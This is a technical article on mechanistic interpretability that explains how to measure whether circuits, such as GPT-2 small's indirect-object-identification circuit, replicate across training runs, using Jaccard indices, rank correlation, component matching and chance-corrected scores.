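# Jaccard and Rank-Correlation Measures of Agreement Between Circuits in Independently Trained Networks

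## Circuits, training runs and the question of replication

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Describing circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. Most of these descriptions come from a single network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when someone reports a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, readers typically do not know whether it would exist if the same design were trained again from a different random starting point, or seed.

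Two training runs of one architecture usually produce networks that perform about equally well, but the circuit for a given behaviour may differ between them. The Jaccard index and rank correlation measure how closely the circuit replicates. The Jaccard index treats each circuit as a set of parts and divides the number of parts the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Rank correlation compares the longer lists from which researchers select those sets, in which every part of the network has a score for how much the behaviour depends on it.

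### One behaviour: finding the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured success by the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives "Mary" as the next word minus the score it gives "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

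GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which all read from the residual stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads can carry information from one position in the sentence to a later one, while MLPs only transform what is already at a single position. IOI depends heavily on carrying information between positions, because "Mary" appears near the beginning of the sentence and the model has to use it at the end.

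Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the 144 heads to the circuit and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move that signal to the last position, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head) then copy the remaining name to the output. Two other heads lower the score of the right answer, which may limit confident mistakes.

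The list contains no MLPs, partly because the investigation concentrated on attention heads. Knocking out one MLP at a time did little harm, except in the first layer, but knocking out all the later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. Anyone comparing the published circuit with another therefore has to check that both searches allowed the same kinds of component. A component is any unit that a circuit can include: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a learned feature, or an edge between two of these.

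An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input, for instance from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. Two circuits can contain the same heads and still differ in their edges. In the graph that Senthil Kumar (2026) uses in *Circuit Condensation*, edges run from the word embedding, every head and every MLP to every later attention layer, every later MLP and the final output. This gives 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small and 43,993 for Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model.

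### From importance scores to a set

Ablation is the basic tool for deciding which heads, such as head 9.9, belong in the circuit. Researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how much the behaviour changes. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but this can feed the rest of the network values unlike any it normally receives, so a drop in performance may reflect the unusual input more than the component's importance. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead used an average taken over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about who is who. Senthil Kumar substitutes the output from a corrupted prompt that has the same form but a different right answer.

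With a corrupted prompt, the score of component $e$ on a clean prompt $x$ is

$$S(e) = L(x \mid e \leftarrow e_{\text{corr}}) - L(x)$$

where $L$ is the measure of success (here the logit difference) and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the component's output on the corrupted prompt. A large negative score means that the model needed the component. Averaging over many prompts leaves one number per component, and the whole list is the importance vector. For the heads of GPT-2 small it has 144 entries.

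Exact ablation needs a separate pass through the network for every component and every prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced it with a linear estimate:

$$S(e) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the component's output begins to change, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant until the output reaches its corrupted value. Scoring every edge then takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The scores are rough estimates, and on a small model that completes Python docstrings they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). But across three tasks, ranking edges by estimated score recovered manually identified circuits better overall than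 a slower automated method based on real ablations did. An importance vector therefore depends partly on the scoring method, so a comparison between two networks is hard to interpret unless both were scored with the same method.

The next step cuts the list down to a set. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by score size and keep the top $k$. Wang and colleagues chose heads by hand, working backwards from the output and looking at each stage for heads that fed the ones they already had. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the whole procedure as an estimate from a sample, in which a finite batch of prompts gives average scores and a selection rule turns them into a circuit. They warn that the rule can turn small fluctuations in the scores into large differences in the circuit. Suppose the rule keeps the top 26 of 144 heads,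 and the heads ranked 26th and 27th swap places. The ranking has hardly changed, but the two sets now share 25 of the 27 heads that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.93. If five heads drop out of the set and five others replace them, the index is 0.68.

Neither measure is new. Statisticians and biologists met the same problem when they searched thousands of genes for the few that mark a disease and found that a slightly different sample of patients gave a different list. Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2007), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, set out to quantify that sensitivity, which they thought the field had neglected. He and Yu (2010), in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, review the measures that followed and group them by whether the result is a subset, a ranking or a vector of scores. They list the Jaccard index under subsets and Spearman's correlation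 under rankings. They also observe that quite different subsets of genes can predict equally well, either because correlated genes stand in for one another or because there is more than one true set. Both situations probably have counterparts in neural networks. But while a gene is the same gene in every sample, head 9.9 in one network need not correspond to head 9.9 in another.

### What a new seed changes

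A seed is the number that starts the random number generator in a training run. It fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. If the run uses dropout, which switches off random units at each step, the seed typically determines which units are switched off. Changing the seed leaves the architecture, data and settings such as the learning rate the same.

Networks that differ only in their random seed can reach the same accuracy and still differ internally. One simple reason is that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and a new seed in effect reassigns it at random. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with all their weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged.

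A deeper reason is that training from different starting weights can lead to different low-error regions. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that networks in these regions can differ in their internal mechanisms and in their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Equal scores on an ordinary test set do not rule out such differences.

Redundancy gives training more freedom in which heads it uses for a task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these, which they called backup name movers, and suspected that dropout was the cause, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. If GPT-2 small has this many heads that can do the same job, there is no obvious reason a second training run would have to give the main role to the equivalent heads.

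Wang and colleagues also use a toy case in which a network has two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. This matters for any overlap score because two researchers studying the same network could each find a different circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits would be zero.

### Why anyone expects agreement

The expectation that independently trained networks will form similar circuits comes from the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out a programme for studying circuits, which consist of features (directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons) and the weights between them. The last of their three "speculative claims" was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had seen curve-detecting neurons in four families of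 image-recognition network, but called this evidence anecdotal.

Olah and colleagues ask whether anyone would seriously study more than humans and a few domestic animals if every animal species had an unrelated anatomy. If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues did not think this would end circuits research, since a circuit in one network is still a fact about that network.

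The standard example in language models is the induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers and saw such heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. This is good evidence that a certain kind of head recurs, but most of those models differ in depth, size or training data, so the evidence concerns a variety of models more than repeated training runs of one model. The definition is also purely behavioural, since a head counts if it passes two tests on repeated random tokens, regardless of its position in the network. Two networks could therefore both have induction heads even if the Jaccard index between their lists of head numbers is zero.

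### Three experiments called "seed stability"

Papers report stability "across seeds" for experiments that have little in common, and the most common kind uses only one trained network. In its appendix on stability across random seeds, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973, from 40 runs on each of 100 image classes. Those seeds controlled random deletions within the circuit-finding procedure, and every run used the same trained network. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), a new seed meant a new draw of example prompts for the language model Gemma-2-2B, and the edges overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. Méloux and colleagues also redraw the prompts, a hundred times. These experiments all measure within-run agreement, which is agreement between repeated extractions from one network, where an extraction is one application of a circuit-finding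 method. Within-run agreement indicates how far to trust the method, but even a perfect score doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

Other work varies the random seed of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to express a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's initial weights, keeping the data and its order fixed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Both were trained on the same Llama model, so the disagreement cannot come from differences in the language model.

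Senthil Kumar's experiments are a borderline case. Each of the three seeds trains a small add-on to a frozen language model, so some weights do change, but the pretrained network stays the same. The statistical tests therefore rightly count the 32 combinations of task and model as independent, rather than the 96 runs. Because the seeds share a pretrained network, the spread across them is also little evidence about replication.

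Only retraining the network tests whether a circuit replicates across networks. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 training runs for each of the shallower configurations and five for each one the size of GPT-2 small. They asked whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. The measured agreement between runs depends on which head in the second network is compared with a given head in the first, such as head 9.9. Repeated extraction from one network doesn't require this choice. Bali and colleagues chose the head with the most similar attention pattern over a fixed set of prompts.

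## Matching components between two networks

Before computing a Jaccard index for two training runs, a researcher has to choose a matching: a rule that decides which component of one network counts as the same as which component of the other. Matching heads by number fails because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, which follows from how the layer combines its heads. If $x$ is the residual stream entering an attention layer of GPT-2 small and $h_1,\dots,h_{12}$ are the layer's heads, the layer passes on

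$$x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x)$$

An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so reordering the heads does not change what the network computes. A layer with 12 heads has 12! (about 479 million) equivalent orderings. This is called permutation symmetry, and the neurons inside an MLP layer have it too, because the layer also adds up their contributions.

Suppose a circuit consists of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and someone copies the network exactly but shuffles the heads within each layer. The same circuit might now consist of heads 9.2, 9.4 and 10.7. The Jaccard index by head number is 0, although the two circuits have the same weights and do the same thing. Rank correlation has the same problem because it compares two importance vectors entry by entry, so the entries must refer to corresponding heads. Edges are harder to match than heads, because an edge has a counterpart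 only if both of its ends do. If a matching finds the right partner for 80% of heads and its errors are independent, it gets both ends right for only 64% of edges.

### By number or by layer

Matching heads by number is still the right rule for two extractions from one network. It is probably also reasonable for two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, since their heads start in the same order. For separately trained networks, it is mainly useful as a control. Agreement by head number should be no higher than agreement between random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and a higher score suggests that the two training runs were not fully independent.

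Layers, unlike heads, have a real order, because layer 5's input includes layer 4's output. A researcher can therefore ignore head numbers and compare how many heads each circuit takes from each layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) found that a neuron's closest counterpart in another training run tended to lie at a similar depth, which is some evidence that depth means the same thing in different runs.

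But this comparison is coarse, since two circuits can have the same number of components in every layer but share no functions. As a control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as a chosen set. In the language model Pythia 1B, the results varied widely between draws, even though a comparison by layer would not distinguish these sets. Layers are more useful for narrowing a finer search. Looking for a head's partner only in the same layer of GPT-2 small leaves 12 candidates instead of 144, but misses any partner in a different layer.

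### By nearest neighbour

Most finer rules compare what components do on the same inputs. The researcher runs both networks on one set of texts and records each head's attention pattern, as Bali and colleagues did, or each neuron's activation at every token. For component $i$ in network A and component $j$ in network B, the usual similarity is the Pearson correlation over $N$ token positions:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i(t)-\mu_i)\,(b_j(t)-\mu_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

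Here $a_i(t)$ and $b_j(t)$ are the activations of components $i$ and $j$ at position $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each component's mean and standard deviation. The nearest neighbour of $i$ is the $j$ with the highest $\rho_{ij}$.

Matching components by their behaviour requires no theory of what any component is for, and the two networks can differ in size. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, let several units share a partner because a wide network has too many units to pair one-to-one with those of a narrow network. Comparing behaviour also avoids comparing directions in the residual stream, which *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues separate runs may rotate relative to each other.

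Matching components by their responses to the same inputs can be misleading, because two components can respond alike but affect the rest of the network differently. The choice of texts also matters. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that push an attention head to attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. If two heads are off on most of the texts, their attention patterns will be nearly the same, even if they do different things when they are on.

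Nearest-neighbour matching is also one-sided, since $j$ can be the best match for $i$ while $j$'s own best match is another component. A stricter version keeps only mutual nearest neighbours. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied it using about 10 million tokens of text and called the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons. Two training runs of Pythia-410M shared 5,178 of their 98,304 neurons, or 5.3%. Two runs of the much smaller Pythia-14M shared 517 of 3,072, or 17%, so the larger model had more shared neurons but a smaller fraction of them.

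A mutual match is not strong evidence by itself. In a table of independent random similarities between $n$ components and $n$ others, each entry has a $1/(2n-1)$ chance of being the largest in both its row and its column, so the $n^2$ entries produce about $n/2$ mutual pairs by chance. Real activations evidently behave differently. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions of one network, so that the correlations compared mismatched inputs, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, probably because a few neurons were the nearest neighbour of many others. Applying the rule to attention heads would require running the shuffled comparison again, because heads may not behave the same way.

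One-sided and mutual matching can give quite different scores. In *SharedSAE* (2026), two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds scored 0.770 by best match and 0.871 by mutual best match. The mutual rule keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match, so its score covers a smaller, better-matched group of features.

### One partner each

One-to-one assignment gives each component at most one partner and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds these pairs without trying every permutation. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 162 image models, each reduced to 50 dimensions. They did so because pairing each dimension with its best match could have matched several dimensions of one model to the same dimension of another.

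The difference is easy to see with two circuits of three components each and these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .90 | .20 | .10 |
| A2 | .85 | .35 | .10 |
| A3 | .10 | .40 | .20 |

Suppose a pair needs a similarity of at least 0.7 to count as a match. The nearest-neighbour rule gives two matches, because A1 and A2 both match B1, while A3's best candidate, B2, has a similarity of only 0.40. One-to-one assignment picks the arrangement with the highest total similarity, which pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 for a total of 1.45. The next-best arrangement swaps the partners of A2 and A3 and totals 1.40. In the chosen arrangement, only A1–B1 reaches the threshold, so there is one match.

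To turn matches into a score, let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the two circuits and $m$ the number of matches. The matched Jaccard index is

$$J_m = \frac{m}{a+b-m}$$

which is the ordinary Jaccard index with matched pairs in place of shared members. Nearest neighbour gives $2/(3+3-2) = 0.5$, and one-to-one assignment gives $1/(3+3-1) = 0.2$. The nearest-neighbour score also depends on the direction of the search. Starting from network B, only B1 finds a partner above 0.7, and the score falls to 0.2.

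The formula only makes sense for one-to-one matches. If all five heads in one circuit resembled the same head in a two-head circuit, nearest-neighbour matching would give $m=5$ and an index of $5/(5+2-5) = 2.5$, above the intended maximum of 1.

One-to-one assignment can lose a strong match when it maximizes total similarity. Suppose A1 has a similarity of 0.95 to B1 and 0.65 to B2, while A2 has 0.65 to B1 and 0.10 to B2. The assignment with the highest total pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (1.30 against 1.05). Both pairs fail the 0.7 threshold, and the near-perfect match between A1 and B1 is lost. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before running the assignment avoids this.

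The table in the example above includes only the members of the two circuits. A stricter procedure matches the whole networks first and then checks whether the partner of each head in circuit A belongs to circuit B. Matching only circuit members can pair a head with a mediocre candidate in the other circuit when its real counterpart lies outside that circuit.

One-to-one matching can give a low score when training divides the same function differently among heads. For example, A1 and A2 may together perform a function that B1 performs alone in network B. The score of 0.2 is still right for a claim that the two circuits have the same parts, because network A uses two heads where network B uses one. If the claim is only that both networks perform the same functions, matching by function makes more sense.

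### By role

A role is a description of what a component does and a test for it. A previous-token head, for example, attends from each token to the one just before it, and a researcher might require at least half of its attention to go there. Two heads match if they pass the same test. Gurnee and colleagues use the term implementation universality for the underlying idea that individual components in different networks carry out the same specialised computation. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* selects heads this way, screening each model separately for induction behaviour.

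Role matching works across networks of any size, and it comes closest to what people usually mean when they say a mechanism recurs. A role can also describe a component's output, which correlations between activations don't capture. Gurnee and colleagues sorted some neurons by their effects and found a large family of later-layer neurons that each raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns.

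The drawback of matching by role is that the result depends heavily on the list of roles and how they are tested. Components with no known role drop out of the comparison, and a loose test can assign the same role to heads with little in common. Several heads can also share a role. If one circuit has three name movers and another has one, their sets of roles agree perfectly on name movers, but a one-to-one match of the heads finds one pair and leaves two heads unmatched. The comparison can also be circular, because a researcher who searches the second network for the roles found in the first will tend to find them and will miss a different solution that nobody thought to test for.

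### By labels from outside the network

The labels in this approach come from people or from linguistics. De Varda and colleagues correlated the units of 12 language models with several such labels, including whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant people rate the meaning of a word. They were testing whether individual units carry meaning, but their procedure could also be used to match units between networks, by pairing the unit in each network that correlates most strongly with the same label.

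Matching units by label avoids comparing the networks directly, so adding another network doesn't change the existing matches. But it only works for properties that someone has labelled, and the best unit for a label may still track it poorly. In every model and for every set of labels, individual units scored well below the best rotated axes that de Varda and colleagues could find, which suggests that much of the labelled information is spread over many units. A unit can also correlate with grammaticality without the network using it to judge grammar.

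### The best of many candidates

Nearest-neighbour matching keeps the largest of many similarities, which tends to be high even when all of them are noise. Suppose an unrelated pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold. A head compared with 144 candidates then has a 13% chance of at least one false match. A neuron compared with the 36,864 candidates in GPT-2 small is practically certain to have one.

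Choosing the best match also inflates similarity between directions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the fact that the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a typical cosine between unrelated directions is about 0.036. The best of 36,864 random candidates would reach about 0.15, roughly four times as much. One-to-one assignment reduces this inflation because each component can be matched only once, but some remains because the algorithm still picks the best of a huge number of arrangements.

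Gurnee and colleagues dealt with the problem by subtracting a baseline. They took GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, ran 100 million tokens through them, and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other networks. Then they repeated the search after a random rotation, which replaces every neuron in a layer with a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference over the set $M$ of other networks:

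$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a rotated neuron. Both terms are the best of the same number of candidates, so the advantage of a large search should largely cancel.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium network, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as firing when the previous token contains a comma. They also tended to match well in all the other networks or in none. The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same threshold and rotated baseline to track five GPT-2 small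 networks through training.

A rotated baseline may not measure chance. In 2026, de Varda and colleagues matched single units between pairs of language models and got an average correlation of 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs. A rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so the rotated network keeps whatever the two models have in common and loses only its alignment with individual units. Most of the 0.25 therefore probably reflects real similarity.

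On this reading, the excess correlation measures how much better single neurons match than mixtures of neurons do, which makes it a good test of whether neurons are a sensible unit of analysis. It is probably too severe as a correction for chance, since it also subtracts similarity that the networks really have in common. The 1 to 5% is better read as the share of neurons that stand out from their layer than as the share with any counterpart. De Varda and colleagues, however, studied the residual stream. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied each pass through their own nonlinearity, which makes them more plausible as natural units, so the gap between single neurons and mixtures may well be larger there.

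Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, which is closer to a test of chance than a rotation is. Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks but keeps the distribution of each neuron's activations. A rotation changes that distribution because mixing thousands of neurons tends to produce a bell curve, whereas the universal neurons in GPT-2 are mostly inactive and occasionally fire strongly.

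Even a shuffled baseline can mislead when comparing networks of different sizes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a common score for the similarity of whole layers, taking the highest value over all pairs of layers. The chance level of that maximum grows with the effective dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating against shuffled inputs turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of single models. The same could happen to a best-match score for heads, so if a calibrated score changes with network size, its raw value and chance level should be reported too.

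Part of the inflation comes from choosing and scoring a match on the same data, and scoring on separate data easily removes it. De Varda and colleagues picked partners on 60% of their 627 sentences and computed the correlation on a separate 20%, a sensible precaution with so few sentences. It would have mattered much less for Gurnee and colleagues, whose 100 million tokens left little sampling noise. It matters more when comparing heads on a few hundred prompts, a sample closer in size to the 627 sentences.

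### Credit for near-duplicates

Statisticians who select genes have a milder version of the matching problem, because an ordinary Jaccard index counts it as a disagreement when one gene stands in for another that is highly correlated with it. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, reviewed measures that give credit for such near-duplicates and proposed new ones. For two selected sets $V_1$ and $V_2$, their score is

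$$\text{SMA} = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2| + \text{Adj} - E}{\sqrt{|V_1|\,|V_2|} - E}$$

$\text{Adj}$ is the credit for features that differ but have a similarity above a threshold (0.9 in the paper). $E$ is the average value of $|V_1 \cap V_2| + \text{Adj}$ for random sets of the same sizes.

They objected to an earlier measure that counts the features in each set with at least one similar feature in the other and averages the two counts. If many features in a large set all resemble one feature in a small set, that measure can reach its maximum even though the sets are very different. Nearest-neighbour matching has the same fault in the table above, where two A components and one B component have a similar partner, so the average credit is 1.5. Bommert and Rahnenführer's preferred version, SMA-Count, takes the smaller count, which is 1. Another version, SMA-MBM, uses the largest possible number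 of one-to-one pairs and also gives 1.

They recommended SMA-Count because it was much faster on large data sets and gave almost the same results. They checked this on all 16,384 ways of choosing two subsets from seven artificial features, and on four real data sets. The two versions might still disagree for circuits. Suppose A1 and A2 both resemble B1, while A3 resembles both B2 and B3. Every component then has a similar partner, so SMA-Count gives a credit of 3, but only two one-to-one pairs are possible. The matched Jaccard index is 1 with $m=3$ and 0.5 with $m=2$. Circuits in which heads split and merge their jobs would show this pattern. There is little reason to use SMA-Count for a circuit of a few dozen heads, since the one-to-one version is quick to compute at that size.

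For separately trained networks, the intersection $V_1 \cap V_2$ is meaningless, and all the agreement has to come from Adj. The adjusted measures fit more naturally when both extractions come from one network. Heads can then be identified across extractions, but one extraction might include a name mover where the other includes a backup with almost the same attention pattern. Adjusted measures would treat this as near-agreement, while the plain Jaccard index treats it as a mismatch. But they don't detect agreement when two sets of components are equivalent only as wholes, with no similar pairs between them. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that every existing stability measure rates such a case as unstable.

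## Computing set overlap and rank correlation

Once the components are matched, comparing two circuits is mostly counting. If circuit $A$ has $a$ components, circuit $B$ has $b$, and they share $r$, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{r}{a+b-r}$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If circuits from two separately trained networks each have $k$ components and $r$ matched pairs between them, the index is $r/(2k-r)$. This is usually lower than $r/k$, the fraction of components they have in common. For example, two ten-head circuits that share five heads score 0.33 because their union has 15 heads.

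### The chance level

Random sets overlap too. Suppose a network has $n$ components and both circuits are random sets of $k$. Each component of $B$ then has a $k/n$ chance of belonging to $A$, so the circuits share $k^2/n$ components on average. Putting this average in place of $r$ gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/n}{2k-k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}$$

The formula slightly understates the true average because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. For 5 heads out of 144, it gives 0.018, while the exact value is 0.020.

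| Circuit | Chance level |
|---|---|
| 5 of 144 heads | 0.018 |
| 72 of 144 heads | 0.33 |
| 200 of 2,041 edges | 0.052 |
| 200 of 32,491 edges | 0.003 |

The last two rows both describe GPT-2 small. The smaller graph treats the input to each attention layer as one destination, while the larger one gives every head separate query, key and value inputs (which determine where the head attends and what it copies). Two random selections of half the heads have a Jaccard index of about 0.33 on average, but for two sets of 200 edges from the larger graph, the same score is about 100 times what chance would give. Interpreting a raw score therefore requires knowing $k$ and $n$.

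A Jaccard index can be low and still be well above chance. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared circuits for the same arithmetic in digits and in words, within each of 13 language models. With circuits made up of the top 1% of units, the average Jaccard index between the digit and word circuits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Chance is 0.005, so even the Italian score is about 14 times chance. Models with more overlap between their digit and English circuits were also more accurate in English ($r = 0.75$).

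Multiples of chance are easy to misread, though. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits made of the top 5% of edges had mean Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 across different variants of one task. The lowest of these means is about 12 times the chance value of 0.026, a slightly smaller multiple than for the Italian arithmetic score. Yet an index of 0.30 means that the circuits share 46% of their edges, while the Italian arithmetic score of 0.069 means that those circuits share 13% of their units. The multiple depends heavily on circuit size because it can't exceed $(2n-k)/k$, which is 199 for the top 1% and 39 for the top 5%.

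Small circuits have a further problem, which is that their scores come in large steps. Two random sets of 5 heads out of 144 share no heads 84% of the time. About 15% of the time they share exactly one, which gives an index of 0.11, or six times the chance level. It is more informative to report how often random sets do at least as well. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, gives the distribution needed for this:

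$$P(r) = \frac{\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Two sets of 5 heads drawn at random from 144 share two or more heads about 0.9% of the time. Even a Jaccard index of 0.25, which corresponds to two shared heads, would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

### Unequal sizes and containment

The Jaccard index can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. If a circuit of 10 components lies entirely inside one of 40, the index is 0.25. Containment divides by the smaller circuit instead:

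$$C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(a,b)}$$

The nested circuits have a containment of 1. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models compute and check arithmetic, reports Jaccard and containment for circuit edges as intersection over union and intersection over minimum. It counts an edge separately at each token position, which enlarges both the circuits and the pool of candidate edges.

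When every circuit keeps the top $k$ components, containment adds no information to the Jaccard index, since each can be calculated from the other. Containment is useful when a performance target sets the circuit size. In one of Senthil Kumar's repeat runs, with the same seed and similar accuracy, an IOI circuit in Qwen3-4B went from 18 edges to 67. Even if the second circuit contained every edge of the first, their Jaccard index would be only 0.27.

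Containment is easy to inflate by making one circuit larger. Its chance level is $\max(a,b)/n$, so a circuit with 40 of 144 heads contains 28% of a random smaller set on average. Containment can also equal 1 for circuits that are not identical, so this value does not by itself show that two circuits are the same.

Senthil Kumar's circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small show that the Jaccard index and containment can rank circuits differently. The method in *Circuit Condensation* repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains an adapter to reproduce the original model's output through those that remain. It keeps a cut only if accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. A circuit of similar accuracy in the unmodified model had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed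 circuit has a higher Jaccard index with the published circuit than the larger one does (0.52 against 0.40), but lower containment (0.71 against 0.96). The larger circuit also includes 36 heads outside the published circuit, and a random set of 61 heads would contain 42% of the published heads on average.

Senthil Kumar also compared the edges of condensed circuits across three seeds. These are the medians for each task over pairs of seeds, with a chance level based on random subsets of the same sizes:

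| Task | Containment | Jaccard index | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Repeated-token induction | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Docstring completion | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

A containment of 0.93 and a Jaccard index of 0.53 are consistent if the larger circuit has about 1.7 times as many edges as the smaller one. At that ratio, the highest possible index is 0.59, so most of the apparent disagreement on IOI probably comes from where the procedure stopped. Docstring completion has a higher Jaccard index than IOI, but its multiple of chance is less than a quarter of IOI's, mainly because its circuits are larger. In Llama-3.2-1B, the docstring circuit has 519 of 8,993 edges, and even two identical circuits of that size would have an index only 34 times chance.

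The three seeds share a frozen pretrained network, so none of these figures measures between-run agreement. That network also seems to determine much of which edges are selected, since a circuit extracted from the unmodified model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, against 8% for a random set of the same size. The table is good evidence that condensation is repeatable, but separately pretrained networks could agree much less.

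### Indices corrected for chance

Kuncheva wanted an index with three properties. For a given $k$ and $n$, it should rise with the number of shared features. Its limits should not depend on $k$ or $n$, and independent random sets should get the same score whatever their size. The solution was to subtract the expected overlap from both the observed overlap and its maximum:

$$I_C = \frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n} = \frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

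Random sets average 0 and identical sets score 1. The example in the paper has two rankings of ten features, which begin 9, 7, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 7, 9, 10, 2. Cutting them at different points gives these results:

| $k$ | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
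| 9 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The Jaccard index is highest in the table at $k=9$, but any two sets of nine features out of ten must share at least eight. The corrected index is negative because the observed overlap of eight is slightly below the average for random sets of that size.

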